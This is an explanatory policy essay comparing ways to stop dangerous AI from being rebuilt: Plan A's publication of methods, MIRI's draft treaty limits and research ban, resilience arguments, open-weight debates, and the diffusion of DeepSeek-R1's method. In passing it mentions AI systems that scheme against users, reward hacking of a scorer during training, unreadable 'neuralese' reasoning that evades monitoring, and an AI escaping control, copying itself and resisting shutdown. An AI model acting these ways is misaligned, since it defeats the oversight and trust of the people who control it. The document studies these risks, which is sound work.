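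The planners also expect publication to weaken the race between companies, since a secret method is now a company's main advantage. They give the example of "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in a form people can't read. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but each company has a motive to explore neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. If every method becomes public immediately, a company that develops neuralese loses some ability to monitor its model and gains little advantage over its competitors.

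Another expected benefit is that companies in many countries could keep up with the leaders, so that no small group controls all the best systems. Plan A is an unusual way to prevent a rebuild, because anyone with enough chips could repeat a published recipe. The plan relies entirely on inspectors to ensure that nobody outside the monitored sites has enough.

The planners admit that a company might avoid safety research if it could not hide embarrassing results. They also expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea. Planned Obsolescence, though enthusiastic, calls it "a very tall order", because it would wipe out some extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. Its writer expects governments to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

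### Whether published methods would outgrow the inspections

When the AI Futures Project announced the plan on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that controls on giant clusters would not be enough. The reader argued that if researchers can still talk freely, someone will probably publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader proposed restricting advanced knowledge to people with security clearances, making it a serious crime to pass it on, and stationing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. The reader answered the complaint that this would drastically slow research by saying that slowing it was most of the benefit.

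Kokotajlo answered that such limits would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, and that the usual reasons for not restricting speech also applied. He was open to the stricter version if the political will appeared and someone found a way to reduce the harm. Another participant asked what would happen if the cleared researchers discovered the efficient algorithm. Both governments would then know it, and each could run it in secret. The first reader agreed that this would still be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery.

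The disagreement depends partly on how many new methods work without much compute. One reader estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, someone with few chips would gain little from most published methods, though a single exception could be enough to build a dangerous system. Another reader worried that new techniques could make existing models with public weights far more dangerous, using much less compute than training a new model.

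Publication might also speed up research, because scientists like to get credit for their work. DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let scientists publish to recruit them. Romeo Dean, one of the planners, found a version of this argument compelling when someone put it to him on a podcast, according to a participant in the AI Futures Project thread. Dean said that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation.

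One critic doubts that regulators could control training methods, and gives a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model seems more capable than its test results suggest. The American regulator has 200 employees, a quarter of whom joined because of an unrelated environmental worry. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later there are signs that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme against their users, and by then only heads of government can get it withdrawn. The critic thinks this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusts governments much more to control chips and factories.

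The story is invented, but it illustrates a real weakness of total transparency. A method becomes public almost as soon as somebody discovers it, before regulators can judge whether it is dangerous. A ban can then stop companies from using the method at monitored sites, but people running a hidden project would still know how it works.

### MIRI's limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop most such methods from being discovered at all. MIRI's researchers believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft sets four limits:

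| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

For a run in the second row, the developer must submit all its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

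The main limit of 10²⁴ operations is low enough that the draft would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which took three times as much compute. The researchers chose it because nobody can predict what amount of training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models trained below the limit stronger over time. The draft limits further training separately because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take those models back, but they may be able to stop people from substantially retraining them.

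To enforce the limits, the draft agreement requires each country to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, all such clusters must be in declared facilities. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected. Each country must update it every 90 days. Moving chips requires two weeks' notice and approval. Companies can keep their chips and continue running existing models on them.

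MIRI's researchers calculate that 16 H100s, working at half of their top 8-bit speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster of that size is therefore too slow to be much use for a banned training run. But it would reach 10²³ operations, the limit on further training, in 73 days. Someone who wanted to add a dangerous ability to a downloaded model could therefore pass that limit without owning any hardware that has to be registered. The researchers mention that the registration threshold might later be lowered to eight chips, but this would only double the time needed.

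### MIRI's ban on research

The register works only if the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model stays about the same. If methods improve threefold a year, as they have done, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unregistered shrinks from 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary people's computers, and MIRI's researchers doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong. Methods can also improve suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

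For this reason, the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would make models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or to get around the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would sort this work into research that may continue under supervision and research that is banned. Governments could not fund or host banned research, or assist it through teaching or publishing, and they would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

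The ban deals with future methods better than old ones. After a laboratory deleted a dangerous model, the staff would still remember the recipe, and only the compute limits would prevent them from using it. Those limits would work well against a recipe that takes 10²⁶ operations, but much less well if somebody could get the same dangerous ability by retraining an existing model.

MIRI's researchers think governments could check compliance with the ban because the research depends on so few people. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they work now and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors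 could also compare declared training runs with the list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone has been doing banned research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

These measures would probably detect a project with hundreds of staff. The researchers concede that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. They answer that most scientists want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would slow the field even if some people ignored it. This is plausible for methods that take a large team to develop, but less convincing for an idea that one person can think of and write down in a few lines.

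The ban would also restrict speech, since it would apply even to a professor who teaches a method with no intention of building a dangerous system. MIRI's researchers write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here, because limits on compute alone would let AI keep improving through better methods. They acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and a similar rule for AI would face the same question. They also accept that governments could abuse powers to monitor training and track researchers. They reply that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, which would endanger freedom far more.

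### Inspections and force

The draft agreement lets any member request an inspection of a suspicious site. The country concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and can be inspected this way at most 20 times a year. But the whole Executive Council must approve each inspection, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want one.

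The draft partly makes up for this. The United States and China each keep their own intelligence operations and receive everything the international body learns. The draft also protects people who report violations from retaliation and offers them and their families asylum. Scientists who know about a secret project may fear superintelligence too, so some of them might speak up.

Countries would normally respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage through cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A country could act on credible evidence before the Council had reviewed the case. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This seems more likely to work against a small country that refuses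 to join than against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons and might not keep such a promise.

### What authorities would need

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), lists three powers that authorities may need for a halt, with or without this particular treaty. They may need to restrict the training of new models, the further training of existing models, and inference, which is the running of finished models. Which power matters most depends on when the halt begins. Once dangerous models exist, limits on new training do little about them, and authorities have to control how people use and modify those models.

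MIRI's draft agreement barely covers running existing models because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that these models could speed up dangerous research very much. That has changed now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. An agreement signed now would probably also have to monitor some inference, which the researchers expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible to do reliably.

Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready the technology is for each measure. Some examples:

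| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting down chip factories, limiting the release of model weights, tracking important researchers |
| Medium: much work still needed | Moving chips to a few declared sites, protecting weights and methods from theft, defining and banning dangerous research, monitoring researchers' computers |
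| Low: no working prototype, or important details undecided | Chips that report their location or enforce limits themselves, monitoring consumer computers, models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes |

The ratings are preliminary and cover only technology. Tracking a researcher's whereabouts and employer, for example, requires no new technology but does require a law that allows it. The measures in the bottom row matter most if compute needs keep falling, because they are the ones that could reach small clusters and models that are already public. One of the cheapest measures is to have developers instruct their models not to help with research into better AI methods. This has become more useful as AI does more of that research, but it would not work for a model that users can retrain.

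In an emergency, authorities would also need to shut systems down quickly. Barnett and colleagues consider this fairly simple while a dangerous AI runs only in data centres, but they are unsure whether it is feasible once copies have spread to personal computers. The options they list for further study include cutting off parts of the power grid.

### If the agreement collapses

Both proposals leave the chips in place. If the United States and China fell out, each could expel the inspectors and soon return its chips to unrestricted training. The problem is greater under Plan A, because the two countries would have spent years building more data centres, and a country that left the agreement would also have all the published methods.

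MIRI's researchers discuss this risk in terms of "breakout time", the time between a country's decision to cheat and its success. They estimate that breakout might take a decade or more if the world had first dismantled its chips and chip factories. They decided against dismantling them because existing AI is useful, and because they think monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough. Under the draft agreement, a country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its registered clusters and its chip-making equipment. The researchers acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

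In the AI Futures Project discussion, the critic who told the story about the Indian company went further and proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, along with the factories and their equipment, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. Rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive a broken agreement. One of the planners replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could become decisive in a world without data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them. The critic thought there was a better than 70 percent chance that spies would find such a project, and added that most of its chips would wear out after about five years.

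In a milder version, governments would stop only the production of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, which means much of the hardware for a dangerous system may not exist yet. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and rival states can easily check whether they are running. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough, possibly even without controls on existing chips or on research. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce Plan A, similarly suggested restricting the supply of chips heavily while letting work on methods continue. The member thought this alone would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

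## The case against relying on denial

Guarding methods and controlling chips are both forms of denial, the attempt to keep an ingredient of AI development away from some people. Critics usually agree that dangerous AI is possible and may be close. But they doubt that anyone can prevent a rebuild for more than a few years without policing a great many harmless people, and they would put most of the effort into limiting the damage a rebuilt system could do.

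### Controls that must cover more people every year

Any given AI ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. Training GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

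A government that decided in 2020 to stop GPT-3's abilities from spreading would have started by monitoring a few companies. By 2024 it would have had to monitor 29 organisations, and eventually it might have had to monitor individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues, like MIRI's researchers, consider this impractical and undesirable.

A rule can avoid the problem by applying to whichever models are the most capable at the time. The ranking test in China's draft export controls does this by covering only the ten most capable models in the world. But a model drops off the list once ten better ones exist, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

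Bernardi and colleagues therefore want governments to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI ability while taking its spread as given. They borrow the distinction from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from living with a warmer climate. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate all three with a criminal who uses a language model to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details private. If the emails arrive anyway, trained staff may recognise them, and the company can limit access to sensitive files to a few people. If the criminal still gets in, false documents among the real ones make the stolen material less useful to buyers.

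These measures work as well against a rebuilt system as against the original or a stolen copy, because none of them depends on who built the model.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, bases a strategy on the same observation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier (the best systems at any time) from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the US power grid. Frontier systems need enormous clusters, so a government can find the people who build them. A fixed capability needs less hardware every year. A dangerous model that a laboratory has just deleted is at the frontier, and few others could rebuild it. But if compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in three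 years and about eight chips in seven or eight years.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would start by monitoring large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they'd have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers can't yet do it. Governments can lengthen it by delaying the spread of the ability, and she approves of the current practice of keeping the best models private until open equivalents appear months or years later. They can also lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. In 2025 she thought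 the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so.

### What nonproliferation would cost

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed resilience as one of the main defences against AI risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explained their objections to nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous AI from spreading, in a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify barring companies from selling some products.

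Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, that its core techniques are well known, and that rival states can catch up within months. A government determined to stop the spread would therefore have to restrict models that anyone can download, then paid access to companies' own models, and might end up controlling what researchers publish. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or prevent AI researchers from moving abroad. The question seems fair, since MIRI's draft agreement would have officials interview and track former researchers.

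They also expect the new powers to last. Other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI, and each could become a reason for more control over what people build and publish, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years.

Nonproliferation also relies on a single barrier, which would fail everywhere at once if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models. A country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more than if it had prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept some controls. They call export controls on chips a modest measure and think that testing models before release could give defenders time. But they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

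Critics of relying on denial blame politics for the neglect of resilience. A president can restrict a few AI companies without Congress, and this feels fair because the companies created the risk. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is not known for managing that combination well.

Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They think some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that AI's abilities alone will determine what happens to society, and so concentrate on slowing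 the development of those abilities.

### The case for open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Once a developer has published the weights, deleting its own copy does not stop others from using the model, and they do not need to rebuild it.

Developers and defenders of these models think the benefits are worth this loss of control. Mistral, a French AI company, has released some models without safeguards and says this will "empower users to test and refine moderation". Bernardi and colleagues list wider benefits: more innovation, more scrutiny by outsiders, less market concentration and a wider distribution of power over decisions. Concentration is a particular concern because strict denial would let a few companies and governments decide who may use the most powerful systems. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond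 the Binary*, add that open weights let outsiders do research they couldn't otherwise do.

They also warn that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, and that people have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of real people without their consent and images of child abuse. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where all three work, would allow openness where society can manage the risks. It wants governments to spend money on monitoring misuse and preparing public institutions for it.

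*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, draws a similar conclusion from the spread of these models. It predicts that AI security will resemble fraud prevention, where banks assume that criminals have good tools and concentrate on catching them. Toner criticizes many members of the open-source community, who she says argue that restrictions would be draconian and ineffective but don't say how to deal with the attacks that would still come.

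### Defending a hospital's computers

Software security has already gone through one change of this kind. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) did billions of dollars of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the remedy was to improve security rather than restrict access to computers. Companies paid people who reported flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and fixed problems faster. They also used fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until a crash exposes a flaw. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human can match, and attackers can download them for free. Defenders still gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

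Resilience might protect a hospital from attackers with a rebuilt AI system as follows. A leading laboratory gives software makers early access to a model that is good at finding flaws, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. The makers use it to find and repair flaws while few attackers have an equally good model. The hospital installs the repairs and monitors its network with software that has learned what normal activity looks like. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) compares such software to an immune system. If an attack still succeeds, the hospital can use backup power and restore its records as it has practised.

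The weak point is probably customers such as hospitals, schools and small government offices, many of which have almost no security staff. A large software company can repair a flaw in days, but the repair protects customers only once they install it. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan consider Glasswing important but insufficient, and want funding for AI-assisted testing well beyond the technology industry.

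### Defending against an engineered virus

In biology, AI may make information easier to find, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to special equipment and do skilled laboratory work. Defenders can intervene at each of these steps. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. If someone releases a virus anyway, disease monitoring can reveal the outbreak early, stockpiled masks can slow it, and factories that are ready to switch production can supply a vaccine sooner. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), adds that an attacker who expects investigators to trace the virus may decide against releasing it.

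Screening DNA orders is also a kind of denial, but of a physical material rather than AI. It works whether the customer learned what to order from a rebuilt model, an open-weight one or a textbook. However, it depends on every supplier taking part, and checking orders against a list of known pathogens may miss a new one. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for a layered system of defence because scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses.

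These defences also take longer to build than most software repairs. Researchers have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's suggestions. If the buffer lasts only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, governments must start on vaccines and monitoring years before anyone trains the model that makes them urgent. The record so far is discouraging. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had begun, and in September 2026 Guerra was still asking for the defences and hoping there was time.

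### Where resilience is weaker

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI system that escapes human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until nobody can supervise it. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human approval of certain decisions, protecting whistleblowers and, as a remedy, removing harmful AI decision-makers from their positions. These measures all assume that people can still remove the system. If a system copied itself to other machines and resisted being shut down, better software security would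 make it harder for the system to spread, but most of the biological defences would help only if it used a biological attack.

The buffer also depends on the first holder of an ability being safe. If a model escapes from the laboratory that built it, the rest of the world gets no time to prepare. Writers for Lawfare similarly point out that rules about releasing models do not address the dangers of models that companies use internally.

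Some attacks may also remain easier than defending against them. An attacker on a power grid needs one flaw that works, while the operator has to find and fix every serious one, often in old equipment. Having a better model than the attacker helps defend software, because a model that finds a flaw can often write the repair too. It helps less in biology. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a similar problem with drugs, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials still take years. Their broader thesis is that people and organisations change slowly, and this slows defenders much more than attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, don't have to reorganise an institution before they can do harm.

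Progress could also come too fast. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

### *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for nonproliferation. Toner calls it unusually clear and summarizes the reasoning behind this position. Advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new disease. Enough people want to do such things that some will try. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion that the only answer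 is to keep dangerous models away from such people.

Under this strategy, governments would track advanced chips, partly through features built into the chips' software. Companies would secure the weights of any model that people could misuse in this way, and developers would add safeguards that make a model less helpful to attackers.

The nonproliferation plan is meant to stop terrorists and other rogue actors. For rivalry between great powers, the strategy relies on deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes this as the threat to sabotage any AI project that a state sees as an imminent danger to its survival. That threat can't stop a small group whose computers nobody has found, so the strategy also needs nonproliferation.

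Better defences can reduce the risk of a catastrophic attack as much as denying groups access to a dangerous model. Suppose 100 groups obtain such a model and each independently has a 1 percent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Keeping the model from 90 of the groups lowers that chance to about 10 percent. Defences that cut each group's chance to 0.1 percent also lower it to about 10 percent, even if all 100 groups have the model. Doing both lowers it to about 1 percent.

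Critics reply that the number of groups won't stay at ten. It grows each year as training gets cheaper, whereas repairs to a power grid last at least until attackers find new flaws. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that smugglers have already brought large numbers of advanced chips into China, and that Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. A Hoover Institution paper argues that states are unlikely to keep to an agreement for long, because compliance is hard to verify, cheating may be in a country's interest, and the technology has too many good uses.

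A defender of nonproliferation can answer that the defences mostly don't exist yet, so even a few months of delay could save many lives. Washington and Beijing also have some reason to cooperate against terrorists, whatever they think of each other, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, which has American and Chinese contributors, examines whether they could. To address the concentration of power, one commenter on the LessWrong post *Falling AI Costs* cites the control of nuclear weapons as a model. The commenter suggests that a single government project could spread authority over its AI across so many people that no small group could turn it against the public. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably be unconvinced, since they already see governments using emergency powers to avoid ordinary checks.

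The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when Toner presses them, to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry at least as much about AI taking over as about terrorists. She thinks they should say so, because denial makes more sense for that purpose. Export controls can't stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce how many companies and states can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a leading model may need.

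## Whether training methods can be kept secret

How much a laboratory gains by guarding its methods depends on how long rivals would need to get them anyway. AI companies have kept methods from each other for years, but the record of how long those secrets lasted is incomplete because outsiders can't count the ones that never came out.

A training method can spread in four ways: its developers publish it, people who know it change jobs or talk, outsiders work it out from a product that uses it, or another group discovers it independently. The security levels in RAND's study mainly obstruct spread through people who know the method, and they cannot prevent independent discovery.

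The Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text, spread in more than one of these ways. DeepMind published them in 2022, but people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them, according to Buck in *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Better security at Anthropic and OpenAI could not have kept the laws secret once DeepMind decided to publish them.

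Leaks through conversation are harder to document. Buck often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. One person who replied to Buck thinks much more information passes between laboratories than from laboratories to the public. Researchers changing jobs probably carry less information from America to China than one might expect. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Still, a few people changing jobs may be enough to pass on an idea that can be explained briefly.

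### OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case of a withheld method involves reasoning models, which are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. An earlier form of the work, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, so by Buck's count the company kept it secret for ten months.

At launch, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more of this training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards, the training data or the model's size. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

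DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, with the weights and a description of the method. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. They started from the pretrained V3 and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The training then repeated a simple cycle:

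1. The model makes 16 attempts at a question that has a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. A program scores each attempt on two things, which count equally: whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning appears in the proper place.
3. The training program compares each score with the others in the group:

   advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

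4. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose all 16 attempts put the reasoning in the proper place, so this part of the score can be left out. Four have the right answer and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. The questions therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

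R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was poor at general writing. To make the finished R1, the team added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ordinary writing data and a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that all this cost $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for V3.

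Guo and colleagues didn't need OpenAI's training method. They had a strong pretrained model and a large supply of checkable questions, and they knew from OpenAI's launch that reinforcement learning had worked for somebody else. DeepSeek may have had a little more help, since the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The team says it did not add such text on purpose, and OpenAI had hidden the reasoning itself. There is also some evidence that the technique stayed largely secret until the launch. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

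Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including its base model, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The two had similar scores on some benchmarks, but benchmark scores can overstate how capable a copy is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue. The claim about R1 is probably exaggerated, but if the standard is economically useful work, the followers took well over a year to catch up with the idea, and the leaders had advanced further by then.

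TinyZero, a project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced DeepSeek's technique within days of its publication. For less than $30 in computing, the group trained a model with 3 billion weights to search for solutions and check them, but only in a number game and in multiplication. In February 2025 another Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, spent about $4,500 on further reinforcement learning for a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from R1's outputs. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 28.9 to 43.1 percent, roughly the level of o1-preview. Neither project produced a broadly capable reasoning model, but anyone with a pretrained model could now reproduce the technique on narrow tasks, as they did.

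### What a written recipe leaves out

A published method can be of little use to someone who lacks the means to apply it. Replicating the largest version of GPT-2, for example, took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld that version, which had 1.5 billion weights, for fear of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their replication that August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

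GPT-3 took much longer to copy. OpenAI described it in a detailed paper in May 2020 and kept only the weights private. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective whose founders wanted to replicate it, got as far as a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Meta released OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size that it considered comparable, in May 2022, almost two years after the paper. Secrecy explains little of that delay. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which was far beyond most groups at the time, and few people had ever run a training job of that size. Meta's engineers had to restart their training run by hand at least 35 times in two months because hardware failed.

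That kind of experience is tacit knowledge, and R1's development offers some examples, each involving a problem that could delay a newcomer by weeks. The first small set of readable examples that the team added damaged the model's reasoning, and its competition score fell from 77.9 to 59.0 percent before another round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0. One setting limits how much a single update can change the model. Setting it too low hurts performance, and setting it too high may make training unstable. Guo and colleagues also avoided using a second AI model to score the reasoning tasks, because in a long training run the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

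Tacit knowledge about training stops being tacit once someone writes it down. The ability to notice the next problem remains tacit, and people learn it mostly by running experiments. A reader of Buck's post similarly argues that someone who could read everything inside a laboratory, but not test ideas there, would gain less than someone who could test them.

Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a good barrier against beginners but a poor one against experienced rivals. DeepSeek had already trained V3, and it had a working reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview appeared. Among those who might rebuild a dangerous system, the governments and companies that have trained large models also have the most computing power.

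### How far behind the followers are

If laboratories kept their methods secret, we would expect them to have a long lead. Several groups measure that lead by how much earlier the best closed models reached the ability that an open-weight or Chinese model has now. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* gathers the group's findings on particular skills. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. The main results of 2026 come from these groups and include AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

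| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
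| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

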